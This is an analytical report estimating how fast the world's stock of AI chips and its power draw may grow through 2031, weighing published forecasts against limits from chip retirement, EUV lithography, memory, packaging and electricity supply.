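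Older chips still work well for running finished models, which is called inference. Ornn estimated the cost per million output tokens (short pieces of text) of running two models, Llama-2-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on rented chips in constant use. Llama-2-70B uses all its parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-120b is a sparse model that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters at a time.

| Chip | Llama-2-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
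|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

The A100's lead on the sparse model is uncertain, because its figure and the H100's come from tests with different setups. The A100's cost on Llama-2-70B is an estimate. A slow old chip can still compete if its rent is low enough, because cost per token is rent divided by output. Ornn argues that long-running agents, batches of evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can tolerate delays and so can use whichever chip is cheapest. Low rents can therefore keep A100s busy for years, even as they produce a shrinking share of the world's output.

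### A range of retirement rates

The share of chips retired each year depends on growth as well as lifespan, because a fast-growing stock contains relatively few old chips. If every chip runs for exactly six years, the retirement rate is about 0.4% a year in a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, 8% in one that grows by 25% a year, and 17% in one that does not grow. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years in its sales data, and the A100's record in 2026 points to the upper end of that range or longer.

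| Case | Retired each year | Chips left after 5 years | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 95% | Chips leave only when they break, apart from a few very old ones |
| Middle | 10% | 59% | Chips serve about five to seven years in a slowly growing stock |
| High | 20% | 33% | Chips serve about five years in a stock that has stopped growing, or a little over three in one growing by 25% a year |

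The low retirement rate is consistent with the current market. Fewer than 1% of the chips on Delta were replaced each year, and few chips are old enough to be retired for other reasons.

The middle rate is based on the ages at which cloud providers withdrew the K80, P100 and V100. If the stock grows by 25% a year, service lives of five to seven years imply that owners retire 6% to 11% of it each year. Failures raise that by up to about one percentage point.

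The high rate would require rents to collapse or owners to replace working chips early. H100s rented for $2.75 an hour on the spot market in September 2026, and that price would have to fall by about 85% to reach the $0.40 that Zeoli counts as their running cost. Rents have already fallen by almost 80% once, from over $8 in the summer of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, although the later price was for one-year contracts. A second drop of that size would take the H100 to about $0.58 and the A100 well below its running cost. Owners would then switch off A100s but could still make a little money on most H100s, so a rate far above 20% is hard to justify for the whole stock.

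The retirement rate would therefore depend partly on what caused a slowdown. If factories could not make enough new chips, high rental prices would keep old chips running and keep the rate near 1%, whereas a collapse in demand would push it towards 20%.

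## How fast do forecasters expect AI compute to grow through 2031?

In 2025 the power needed to run the installed stock of AI chips grew about 2.2-fold, to 30 GW for whole data centres. That growth is almost certain to slow by 2031, because six more years at the same pace would take AI data centres to about 3,400 GW, roughly the world's current average electricity use. Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will begin and how far growth will fall. Their best-known figures are hard to compare because some cover the world's stock, some a single company and some the largest training run.

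### Why the largest training runs can outgrow the stock

The compute used in the largest training run is the product of four numbers: the world's stock of chips, the share of that stock one company uses, the share of that company's chips used for the run, and the few months the run lasts. Their growth factors multiply too, so the largest run can grow faster than the stock while either share is rising or runs are getting longer.

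The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. For that scenario, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Each year, the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold and the company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the stock of AI compute roughly tripled. Growth in the stock therefore contributed more than Dean expected, and OpenAI's rising share contributed somewhat less, a factor of about 1.3. This is only one year's evidence, and in 2024 the stock appears to have grown slightly faster than OpenAI's compute, though gaps in Epoch AI's early data probably exaggerate the stock's growth.

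One company's compute can grow faster than the industry's if it takes over chips that others would have used. In 2026 Anthropic increased its compute without adding to the world's total by agreeing to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e.

AI companies' compute cannot grow faster than the world's stock indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the stock. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

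The largest training runs face a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), the compute used in these runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute has grown 2.3-fold a year. A frontier run uses about 2.5% of that stock while it lasts. If runs stopped getting longer, that share would have to double roughly every year for the trend to continue, and a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years.

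The pre-control share depends only on the total stock of chips. Leading companies' growth could slow because they already hold most of the chips, even if world shipments were rising as fast as before. Growth in the total stock could also slow unnoticed for a few years while those companies kept increasing their share of it.

### Existing trends to 2030

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes the main case for continued growth. Epoch AI extended each trend and then looked for an obstacle large enough to break it. If the trends hold, developers in 2030 would train the largest models with about 1,000 times the compute used for the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Each year, the total computing power of the stock of AI chips would grow 2.3-fold and AI's electricity demand about 1.6-fold.

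Epoch AI considered investment, training data, electricity, chip production and delays in passing data between chips, and found that none would clearly stop the growth trend in AI compute before 2030. It judged investment the most uncertain, since spending plans matched the trend only until 2028. It thought the most likely causes of a break were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power. Automating AI research could also break the trend, possibly by speeding up growth.

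Both rates proved too low for 2025. The 2.3 figure matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Nvidia alone, and Epoch's later count of all the main chip designers showed faster growth. *AI in 2030* also forecast that AI would use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030. At today's level of electricity demand, that is an average of about 40 GW, not much more than the chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw at full power.

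### AI 2027 and its revision

Dean multiplied two trends to get the growth of the stock. Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to improve 1.35-fold a year, and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year through 2027, limited by high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one module). After 2027, Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, to cut growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year.

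The forecast for 2025 can now be set against Epoch AI's estimates:

| | AI 2027 forecast | Epoch AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | just under 7 million |
| Shipments in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |

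The total came out nearly right because Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million H100e, but the stock would reach a little over 50 million if shipments kept growing at their recent rate.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with their scenario, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. Their best guess, which they stressed was uncertain, was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If they are right, the largest training run hardly grew for about a year, while OpenAI's total compute quadrupled.

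The twofold difference in power comes mostly from different assumptions about power per H100e, not from the number of chips. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e in 2025 for the whole data centre. Epoch AI's method gives an average of about 1,500 watts across the stock of chips, and almost 1,200 even for the efficient B200. AI 2027's power figures therefore need to be roughly doubled to be comparable with Epoch AI's.

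The same caution applies to the scenario's most quoted compute figure, 435 GW by 2030, which Europe 2031 takes from the spreadsheet behind the forecast. AI 2027 gives 15 GW for 2025, so this figure implies 29-fold growth in five years, or almost a doubling every year. That is hard to reconcile with the wafer shortage in Dean's text. The forecast adds 33 GW in 2027. If yearly additions then grew only 1.25-fold a year, the total in 2030 would be about 220 GW. To reach 435 GW, they would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, which would require each unit of chip area to draw almost 50% more power every year.

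The AI Futures Project later lowered its forecast to 300 GW by 2030, according to an early draft of the Europe 2031 page. This is a cut of less than a third, but the starting point had also risen. If the revised forecast starts from the 30 GW that Europe 2031 uses for the start of 2026, the stock grows tenfold by 2030 instead of 29-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year instead of almost twofold.

Europe 2031's page, published in June 2026, described the AI Futures Project's revision as forthcoming. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, followed on 9 July. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040* site also lists a supplement on compute. Policy would determine compute growth under such an agreement,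 so the scenario's path cannot simply replace a forecast for a world without one.

### Europe 2031's slowdown

Europe 2031 projects that yearly growth in the stock of AI compute, historically 3.4-fold and now about 2.2-fold, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the stock reaches about 370 GW. It attributes the slowdown to supply bottlenecks, chiefly in EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Starting from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, the stock would grow by an average of about 1.5-fold a year if the 370 GW figure is for the end of 2031, or nearly 1.7-fold if it is for the beginning.

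According to the draft, the last step of this path comes from a logistic fit, an S-shaped curve on which growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling. The fit extends the AI Futures Project's 300 GW in 2030 to 373 GW in 2031, a 1.24-fold increase. The 1.25 figure therefore comes more from the shape of the curve than from any separate estimate of what factories could make in 2031. It also differs in meaning from Dean's 1.25, which is the growth in yearly chip output.

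Shipments remain large on this path. Growing from 300 to 373 GW adds 73 GW in a year, more than four times the 16 or 17 GW the industry added in 2025. The growth rate is low because the existing stock is so large.

Europe 2031 treats the fall in the growth rate from 3.4 to 2.2 as the start of its predicted slowdown. The fall is weak evidence of a supply limit, because the earlier rate includes the surge of 2023, and You found that growth in shipments has been fairly steady since then. The forecast is too recent to test properly. If the stock reaches a little over 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and its efficiency improves as much as it did in 2025, its power draw will have roughly doubled over the year, which would fit the start of Europe 2031's path.

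### What happens if spending stops growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from money instead of factories, and follows the single largest training system of its day:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Over those four years the system's speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year.
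2. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Most of the remaining growth comes from bigger budgets. The H100 system cost $4 billion to $5 billion including its data centre, and Abilene $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of about 2.35-fold a year.
3. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably cannot happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.
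4. Once budgets level off, only the 1.4-fold improvement in value for money remains. Systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that would take until about 2050.

A commenter on the post estimates later growth at about 1.56-fold a year, from a 1.3-fold increase in chip output and a 1.2-fold improvement in hardware. The commenter suspects that Nesov's rate is too low partly because it holds chip makers' profit margins fixed, when a stall in spending would force them down. The counter-argument in the same thread is that lower margins would bring only a one-time gain, and that even a 60% cut in a system's cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

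The first steps of Nesov's forecast have proved broadly accurate. xAI planned to expand its Colossus 2 data centre to about 1.4 million H100e in 2026, more than the roughly 1.1 million Nesov expected at Abilene. Funding has also been easier to find than Nesov assumed. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital expenditure is approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer looks hard to fund, though a $770 billion one still does.

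Nesov's 1.4 is the growth in what a fixed budget can buy, not in the world's stock. One scenario for the stock is that spending across the industry rises by 70% a year through 2028, the recent pace at the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), and then stays flat. Chips improve about as fast per dollar as per watt, so the gigawatts added each year would follow spending fairly closely, rising from 16.5 in 2025 to about 81 in 2028 and then levelling off. The stock would reach about 350 GW at the end of 2030 and 430 GW a year later, with growth slowing to 1.23-fold in 2031. This limit on budgets gives almost the same growth rate as Europe 2031 derives from a limit on factories.

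In August 2025 the research firm Omdia forecast that sales of AI data-centre chips would level off much earlier. It put them at $123 billion in 2024, $207 billion in 2025 and $286 billion in 2030, or growth of 7% a year after 2025. The forecast already looks far too low. If chip sales rise in line with the hyperscalers' spending, they will reach about $350 billion in 2026, more than Omdia forecast for 2030.

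### The forecasts in gigawatts

The table applies each forecast's growth to the same starting point, 30 GW for whole data centres at the end of 2025. Nesov and Omdia forecast spending, which is converted into gigawatts as above, so the totals shown for them are not their own.

| Forecast | Yearly growth in power | As published, for 2030 | End of 2030, from 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2025 repeated, for comparison | 2.2-fold throughout | – | 1,550 GW |
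| AI 2027 (April 2025) | About 2-fold throughout | 435 GW | 870 GW |
| Spending flat after 2028 (Nesov, 2025) | 1.9-fold, falling to 1.2 by 2031 | None for the stock | 350 GW |
| Epoch AI, trends continue (September 2025) | 1.6-fold throughout | 1.2% of world electricity | 315 GW |
| Europe 2031 (June 2026), with the AI Futures Project's revision | 2.2-fold, falling to 1.25 by 2031 | 300 GW | 300 GW |
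| Omdia (August 2025) | 1.6-fold, falling to 1.2 by 2031 | $286 billion of chip sales | 130 GW |

Epoch AI's case for continued growth and the two later slowdowns give compute stocks within about 20% of each other in 2030. Epoch AI's 1.6-fold annual growth is already well below the industry's growth in 2025, and Europe 2031 has several years of faster growth before its slowdown takes effect. The choice between them matters more after 2030, when the stock would keep growing 1.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's path but at most 1.25-fold on the other two.

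Forecasting errors so far give some reason to favour the higher forecasts. AI 2027 and *AI in 2030* both underestimated how fast the stock would grow in 2025, and Omdia's forecast was probably too low within a year. But these errors don't show whether growth will slow late in the decade, because that depends on limits the industry has yet to reach.

Even the slowdown in Europe 2031 is milder when measured in H100e than in power. If new chips keep delivering 30% to 40% more computation per watt each year, and the stock follows a smooth path between Europe 2031's figures, compute would still grow 1.5- to 1.6-fold in 2031. If that growth continued and no chips were retired, the share of compute held by chips shipped before a control that began at the end of 2030 would halve in about a year and a half, compared with three years for their share of power.

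## Could chip manufacturing slow the growth?

Europe 2031 predicts a slowdown caused mainly by EUV lithography, but other steps in production can also limit the output of AI chips. In 2026 the tightest limits were factory space and memory. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres, expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. He gave this forecast in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Europe 2031 based its upper bound on an estimate from the same interview.

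### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then add or remove material. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which most new AI chips use, goes through about 70 lithography passes. About 20 of those passes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light because their patterns are so fine.

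Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM memory chips on separate wafers from the processors and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC or another firm then joins the HBM to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Manufacturers cannot quickly shift capacity between these steps, because processor fabs need a different mix of machines from memory fabs.

Patel estimates that filling a 1 GW data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

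### Wafers

In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, estimate that AI takes just under 60% of the wafers made with this process in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. They estimate that phone makers take 437,000 in 2026, which implies that TSMC makes more than a million 3-nanometre wafers that year. TSMC expanded late, as its yearly capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, although the AI boom began at the end of 2022.

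TSMC cannot just order more machines, because it has no room for them. A fab takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, whereas a data centre takes less than one. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. In September 2026, Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3-nanometre process, its 2-nanometre successor and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply.

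TSMC is now expanding faster than ever before. 张, in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's results call in October 2026, lists nearly 25 projects under way. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Even the urgent projects take time:

- TSMC has finished the building of its second Arizona fab and is installing equipment. It has moved the start of mass production forward, to the third quarter of 2027.
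- It has added a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, to its earlier plans because of customer demand. Mass production there should start in the first half of 2028.

On the same call, TSMC said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). The company's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year. Most of the new capacity will go to advanced processes, so advanced-process capacity should grow faster than the total. TSMC still plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but most of that money will not produce wafers until 2028 or later.

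### Memory

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the version that Rubin uses. Each AI chip also carries more memory. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They started again only after prices rose, and Patel expects no significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, much of the extra HBM has to come from wafers that would otherwise go into phones and computers. Patel's firm projects that smartphone sales, recently about 1.1 billion a year, could fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. In the same week, Chiam and colleagues assumed a smaller fall of 10% to 15% in shipments of consumer devices.

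A deep cut in consumer device shipments would add much less HBM than the DRAM it frees. By the same estimate, a 25% cut would release 7% of the world's DRAM, nearly 80% as many bits as all the HBM customers want in 2026. Because HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, the same wafers would yield only 20% to 26% more HBM. Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than they used to, since ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable.

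### Packaging

CoWoS packaging was the main bottleneck earlier in the boom. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, reports that TSMC plans to double its capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. If the doubling takes two years, capacity will grow about 40% a year. The number of finished packages will grow more slowly because packages are getting larger, but each will also hold more computing power.

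Analysts disagree about how much packaging still limits output. Summarising research by the energy-data company Enverus in *The Binding Constraint*, Haubert (2026) calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues thought it was easing, and argued that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it will not have. Chip designers can also have their chips packaged by Amkor, ASE or Intel, which has its own technology. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, July 2026) described orders already moving to other packaging firms. There is no alternative to TSMC on a similar scale for 3-nanometre wafers, so packaging is unlikely to be what limits growth late in the decade.

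### How many gigawatts EUV machines could support

An EUV machine makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser, then directs it onto the wafer with a series of nearly perfect mirrors. ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker, can build about 70 of these machines a year, at $300 million to $400 million each. Patel estimates how many AI chips they could support:

1. The 55,000 3-nanometre wafers for one gigawatt each need about 20 EUV passes, or 1.1 million in total. The 5-nanometre and memory wafers bring this to roughly 2 million.
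2. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
3. One gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
4. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML will add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, for a total of around 700.
5. If those 700 machines worked only on AI chips, they could support 200 GW of new chips a year.

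Europe 2031 turns this yearly rate into a total for 2026 to 2031. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, which could support 780 to 870 GW over the period, or 390 to 430 GW if half their capacity went to AI. If the number of machines rose steadily from 275 to 700 over six years, the average would be just under 490, enough for about 840 GW, which is within the full-capacity range.

Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW in 2031, which is below that limit. Of this, 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so the forecast requires only about 343 GW more, or 39% to 44% of what the world's EUV machines could make. Using 30% of EUV capacity would not be enough, because it would yield only 235 to 260 GW.

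Haubert projects that AI's share of EUV capacity will rise from 20–25% in 2025 to 30% by 2030, reasoning that existing capacity is already committed to other customers. The 30% figure looks too low, given how quickly AI is taking over the 3-nanometre process. However, AI's share of EUV capacity will rise more slowly than its share of 3-nanometre wafers, because many phone chips are moving to the 2-nanometre process, which also needs EUV.

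The output of each machine is just as uncertain. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a thread about the SemiAnalysis article on the industry forum SemiWiki, user nl pointed out that ASML specifies 165 and 220 wafers an hour for two recent models, two to three times Patel's figure. At those speeds the ceiling would be 400 GW a year or more. But the specifications assume a particular dose of light, and nl wondered whether TSMC uses about twice as much, which would roughly halve the speed to between 80 and 110 wafers an hour.

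The table shows how many gigawatts of AI chips 700 machines could support each year:

| AI's share of EUV capacity | 75 wafers an hour | 110 wafers an hour | 165 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 GW | 88 GW | 132 GW |
| 50% | 100 GW | 147 GW | 220 GW |
| 70% | 140 GW | 205 GW | 308 GW |
| 100% | 200 GW | 293 GW | 440 GW |

Chip shipments in 2025 fit the lower speeds better. If AI used 20% to 25% of the capacity of 250 to 300 machines, Patel's method gives 14 to 21 GW for that year, consistent with the 16 or 17 GW that the industry added according to Epoch AI's data. At 165 wafers an hour, the same method gives 31 to 47 GW, about two to three times the amount added. This check is rough because AI's share of capacity is an estimate and the chips of 2025 needed a different mix of wafers from Rubin.

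Haubert's own forecast of AI chip production in 2030 is 25 GW a year, with a range of 18 to 35. This is lower than the table's 60 GW for the same 30% share, probably because Haubert counts only the power drawn by the chips, while the table counts the whole data centre. Haubert's figure for production in 2023, 1.2 GW, is close to what the chips alone would draw. With Epoch AI's allowance for servers, networking and cooling, 25 GW becomes about 62 GW.

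### Why growth slows but does not stop

AI chip production can grow because the industry builds more capacity or because AI takes a larger share of existing capacity. Taking a larger share is quicker but can't go on for long. The rise in AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027 would let AI chip designers buy over 40% more of them even if TSMC added no capacity. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only another 16%.

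AI chipmakers can gain little more capacity by taking over wafers now used for phone chips. A quarter of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 would be enough for about 2 GW of Rubin chips, by Patel's figures, and the industry is likely to add around 30 GW that year. AI chipmakers could take over phone capacity again when they move to the 2-nanometre process, which so far makes mostly phone chips, but they can do this only once with each new process.

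EUV capacity follows the same pattern. The next table starts with 275 machines and 30 GW of installed chips at the beginning of 2026, and adds machines roughly as Patel expects. It assumes that AI's share of the machines' capacity rises from 30% in 2026 to 50% in 2030 and then stays there, and that owners retire no chips.

| Year | Machines at mid-year | AI's share | New AI chips | Growth in new chips | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
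|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 310 | 30% | 27 GW | 61% | 57 GW | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | 385 | 35% | 39 GW | 45% | 95 GW | 1.7-fold |
| 2028 | 470 | 40% | 54 GW | 40% | 149 GW | 1.6-fold |
| 2029 | 563 | 45% | 72 GW | 35% | 221 GW | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | 660 | 50% | 94 GW | 30% | 315 GW | 1.4-fold |
| 2031 | 760 | 50% | 109 GW | 15% | 424 GW | 1.3-fold |

When AI's share stops rising in 2031, growth in shipments falls from 30% to 15%. Shipments still grow because ASML keeps adding machines and the old ones keep working. In 2031 the industry would add more than six times as many gigawatts as it did in 2025.

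The limit on EUV machines therefore produces a gentler slowdown than Europe 2031 predicts. The stock still grows by about a third in 2031, rather than a quarter. If AI's share stayed at 30% throughout, the stock would grow by 28% in 2031 but reach only 300 GW. For the stock to reach 370 GW and its growth to slow to 25%, the industry would have to grow quickly until about 2030 and then hit some further limit.

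Fab capacity could limit the growth. Europe 2031 projects that the industry will add 73 GW in the last year of its forecast. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would take about 4 million wafers from TSMC's most advanced processes, up to four times the number TSMC makes on the 3-nanometre process in 2026. Capacity for such wafers might therefore have to grow by about 30% a year.

### Reasons to expect more output

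Production of EUV machines could also grow faster than Patel assumed. In March 2026 Patel thought even an aggressive expansion would take ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. By October ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). If both increases apply to EUV machines, output would go from 70 in 2026 to about 118 in 2028. Even this would not meet demand, and ASML is looking for ways to expand further from 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

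The extra machines would take years to make much difference because so many are already in use. If ASML's output reached 118 machines a year in 2028 and stayed there, the world would have about 790 machines at the end of 2030 instead of 710, an increase of 11%. If output instead grew another 30% in both 2029 and 2030, the total would be about 910.

ASML can't expand much faster by spending more, because it depends on specialised suppliers. Patel guesses that Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, probably has fewer than a thousand people on this work. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that chip equipment makers blamed their delays on component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chipmakers have a strong incentive to solve the problem, since the three and a half machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre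 that uses those chips costs about $50 billion.

Faster machines may help more than extra ones. Patel deliberately left out speed improvements, though ASML has made its EUV machines considerably faster since the first ones and is still doing so. If the average machine handled 94 wafers an hour in 2030 instead of 75, the ceiling would rise by a quarter, more than twice the effect of the extra machines in ASML's current plan.

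Chipmakers are also more willing to build than before. They have been cautious because past booms left factories idle, but ASML (2026) reported in April that its customers were speeding up their expansion, supported by long-term agreements with their own customers. TSMC is in talks with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, about using some of its capacity. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom, the dust-free space that houses the machines, in a year or two, but that a newcomer would take much longer to learn how to make advanced chips.

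A ceiling in gigawatts doesn't account for better chip designs, which get more computing power from each wafer. If performance per unit of chip area improved 1.35-fold a year, as AI 2027 assumed, and wafer supply grew by 15%, shipments measured in H100e would still grow about 1.55-fold a year. Memory makers also hope to introduce DRAM with many layers of cells around the end of the decade, which would store far more bits for each EUV pass.

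In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel says he thinks that designing models, software and chips together improves performance far more than faster chips do, with several twofold gains combining into a hundredfold one. With such gains, a wafer shortage would limit AI capabilities less, but a control would not have more chips or H100e to cover.

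Older processes offer another way around the shortage. TSMC still has a lot of capacity for 7-nanometre chips, the generation of the A100, and Chinese fabs make such chips without any EUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the March interview, pointed out that a Blackwell chip does only about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an A100, and that part of that gain comes from better design. New chip designs made on the old process might therefore add 50 or 100 GW.

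Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger because chips spend so much time exchanging data. When running large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper generation, although TSMC makes both on much the same process. This partly supports the host's argument, since it suggests design matters more than process, and a new 7-nanometre chip could use some of Blackwell's features. Patel agreed that some would carry over and companies might turn to old fabs if they became desperate enough for compute.

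These chips would still need HBM and packaging. They would also increase the stock by a larger percentage in gigawatts than in compute, because chips made on older processes use more power per H100e.

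## Could electricity supply slow the growth?

In many places where companies want to build data centres, the grid cannot quickly supply enough electricity. The world generates far more electricity than AI uses, but AI companies lack the lines and equipment to bring it to particular sites, or the generators to produce it there.

### What a data centre needs before its chips can run

High-voltage lines carry electricity from a power station to a substation near the data centre, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, then divides the supply between parts of the site and cuts off any part that develops a fault. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment has to run whenever they do. A site cannot use its chips if any of these things is missing.

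AI chips put unusual demands on this equipment. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak power demand as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report summary from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The servers' power use also swings repeatedly by more than half their rated capacity within a second, so operators add batteries to steady the supply.

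Epoch AI already allows for one or two quarters between a chip's delivery and its first use, and a shortage of power could lengthen that wait. If chipmakers delivered 40 GW of chips a year and data centres could power only 30 GW of them, 10 GW would be in storage after one year and 20 GW after two.

Buyers would not let a backlog of unpowered chips grow for long, because a chip in storage earns nothing while rental prices fall. They would cut their orders, and shipments would fall towards the number of chips that data centres could power. Until then, the backlog would add to the stock of chips shipped before controls.

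### The IEA's forecast in gigawatts

The IEA forecast in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, double the current level. The forecast comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency also warned of strain on grids and equipment supply.

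The IEA's figure covers all data centres and measures energy used over a year, whereas the AI forecasts measure capacity. The conversion takes three steps:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 TWh a year is an average of 114 GW. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, so the increase is 59 GW.
2. The IEA expects 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI*. Average use rises by only half as much, which implies that new data centres use about half of their capacity.
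3. More than three quarters of the new capacity, or at least 90 GW, is for AI servers. Adding the 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 gives about 120 GW in 2030.

Europe 2031, Epoch AI's trends and Nesov's spending limit all imply 300 to 350 GW by the end of 2030, two and a half to three times the IEA's figure. The IEA's figure is closer to the 130 GW implied by Omdia's forecast of chip sales, but actual sales already seem to have outpaced that forecast.

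Without the conversion, the gap would look about twice as wide, because 120 GW of capacity at half use draws an average of 60 GW. The IEA says data centres use less than their full capacity because developers often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and fill their buildings with servers gradually. A site that opens in late 2030 also adds little to that year's energy use.

The rest of the gap comes from growth. On the IEA's path, the industry adds an average of 18 GW of AI capacity a year, barely more than the 16 or 17 GW of chips it added in 2025. The industry will probably add around 30 GW in 2026, which would leave only 60 GW for the next four years. To stay on the IEA's path, yearly additions would have to fall by half in 2027 and stay there, while TSMC and its suppliers are expanding.

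The IEA's own satellite data also suggest faster growth. The capacity of "AI factories", its term for the most advanced AI data centres, more than tripled in 18 months, or more than doubled each year. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency counts 93 large AI factories with a projected capacity of about 50 GW. O'Sullivan describes them as under construction. If so, they alone would account for over half of the 90 GW, with four years left in the decade.

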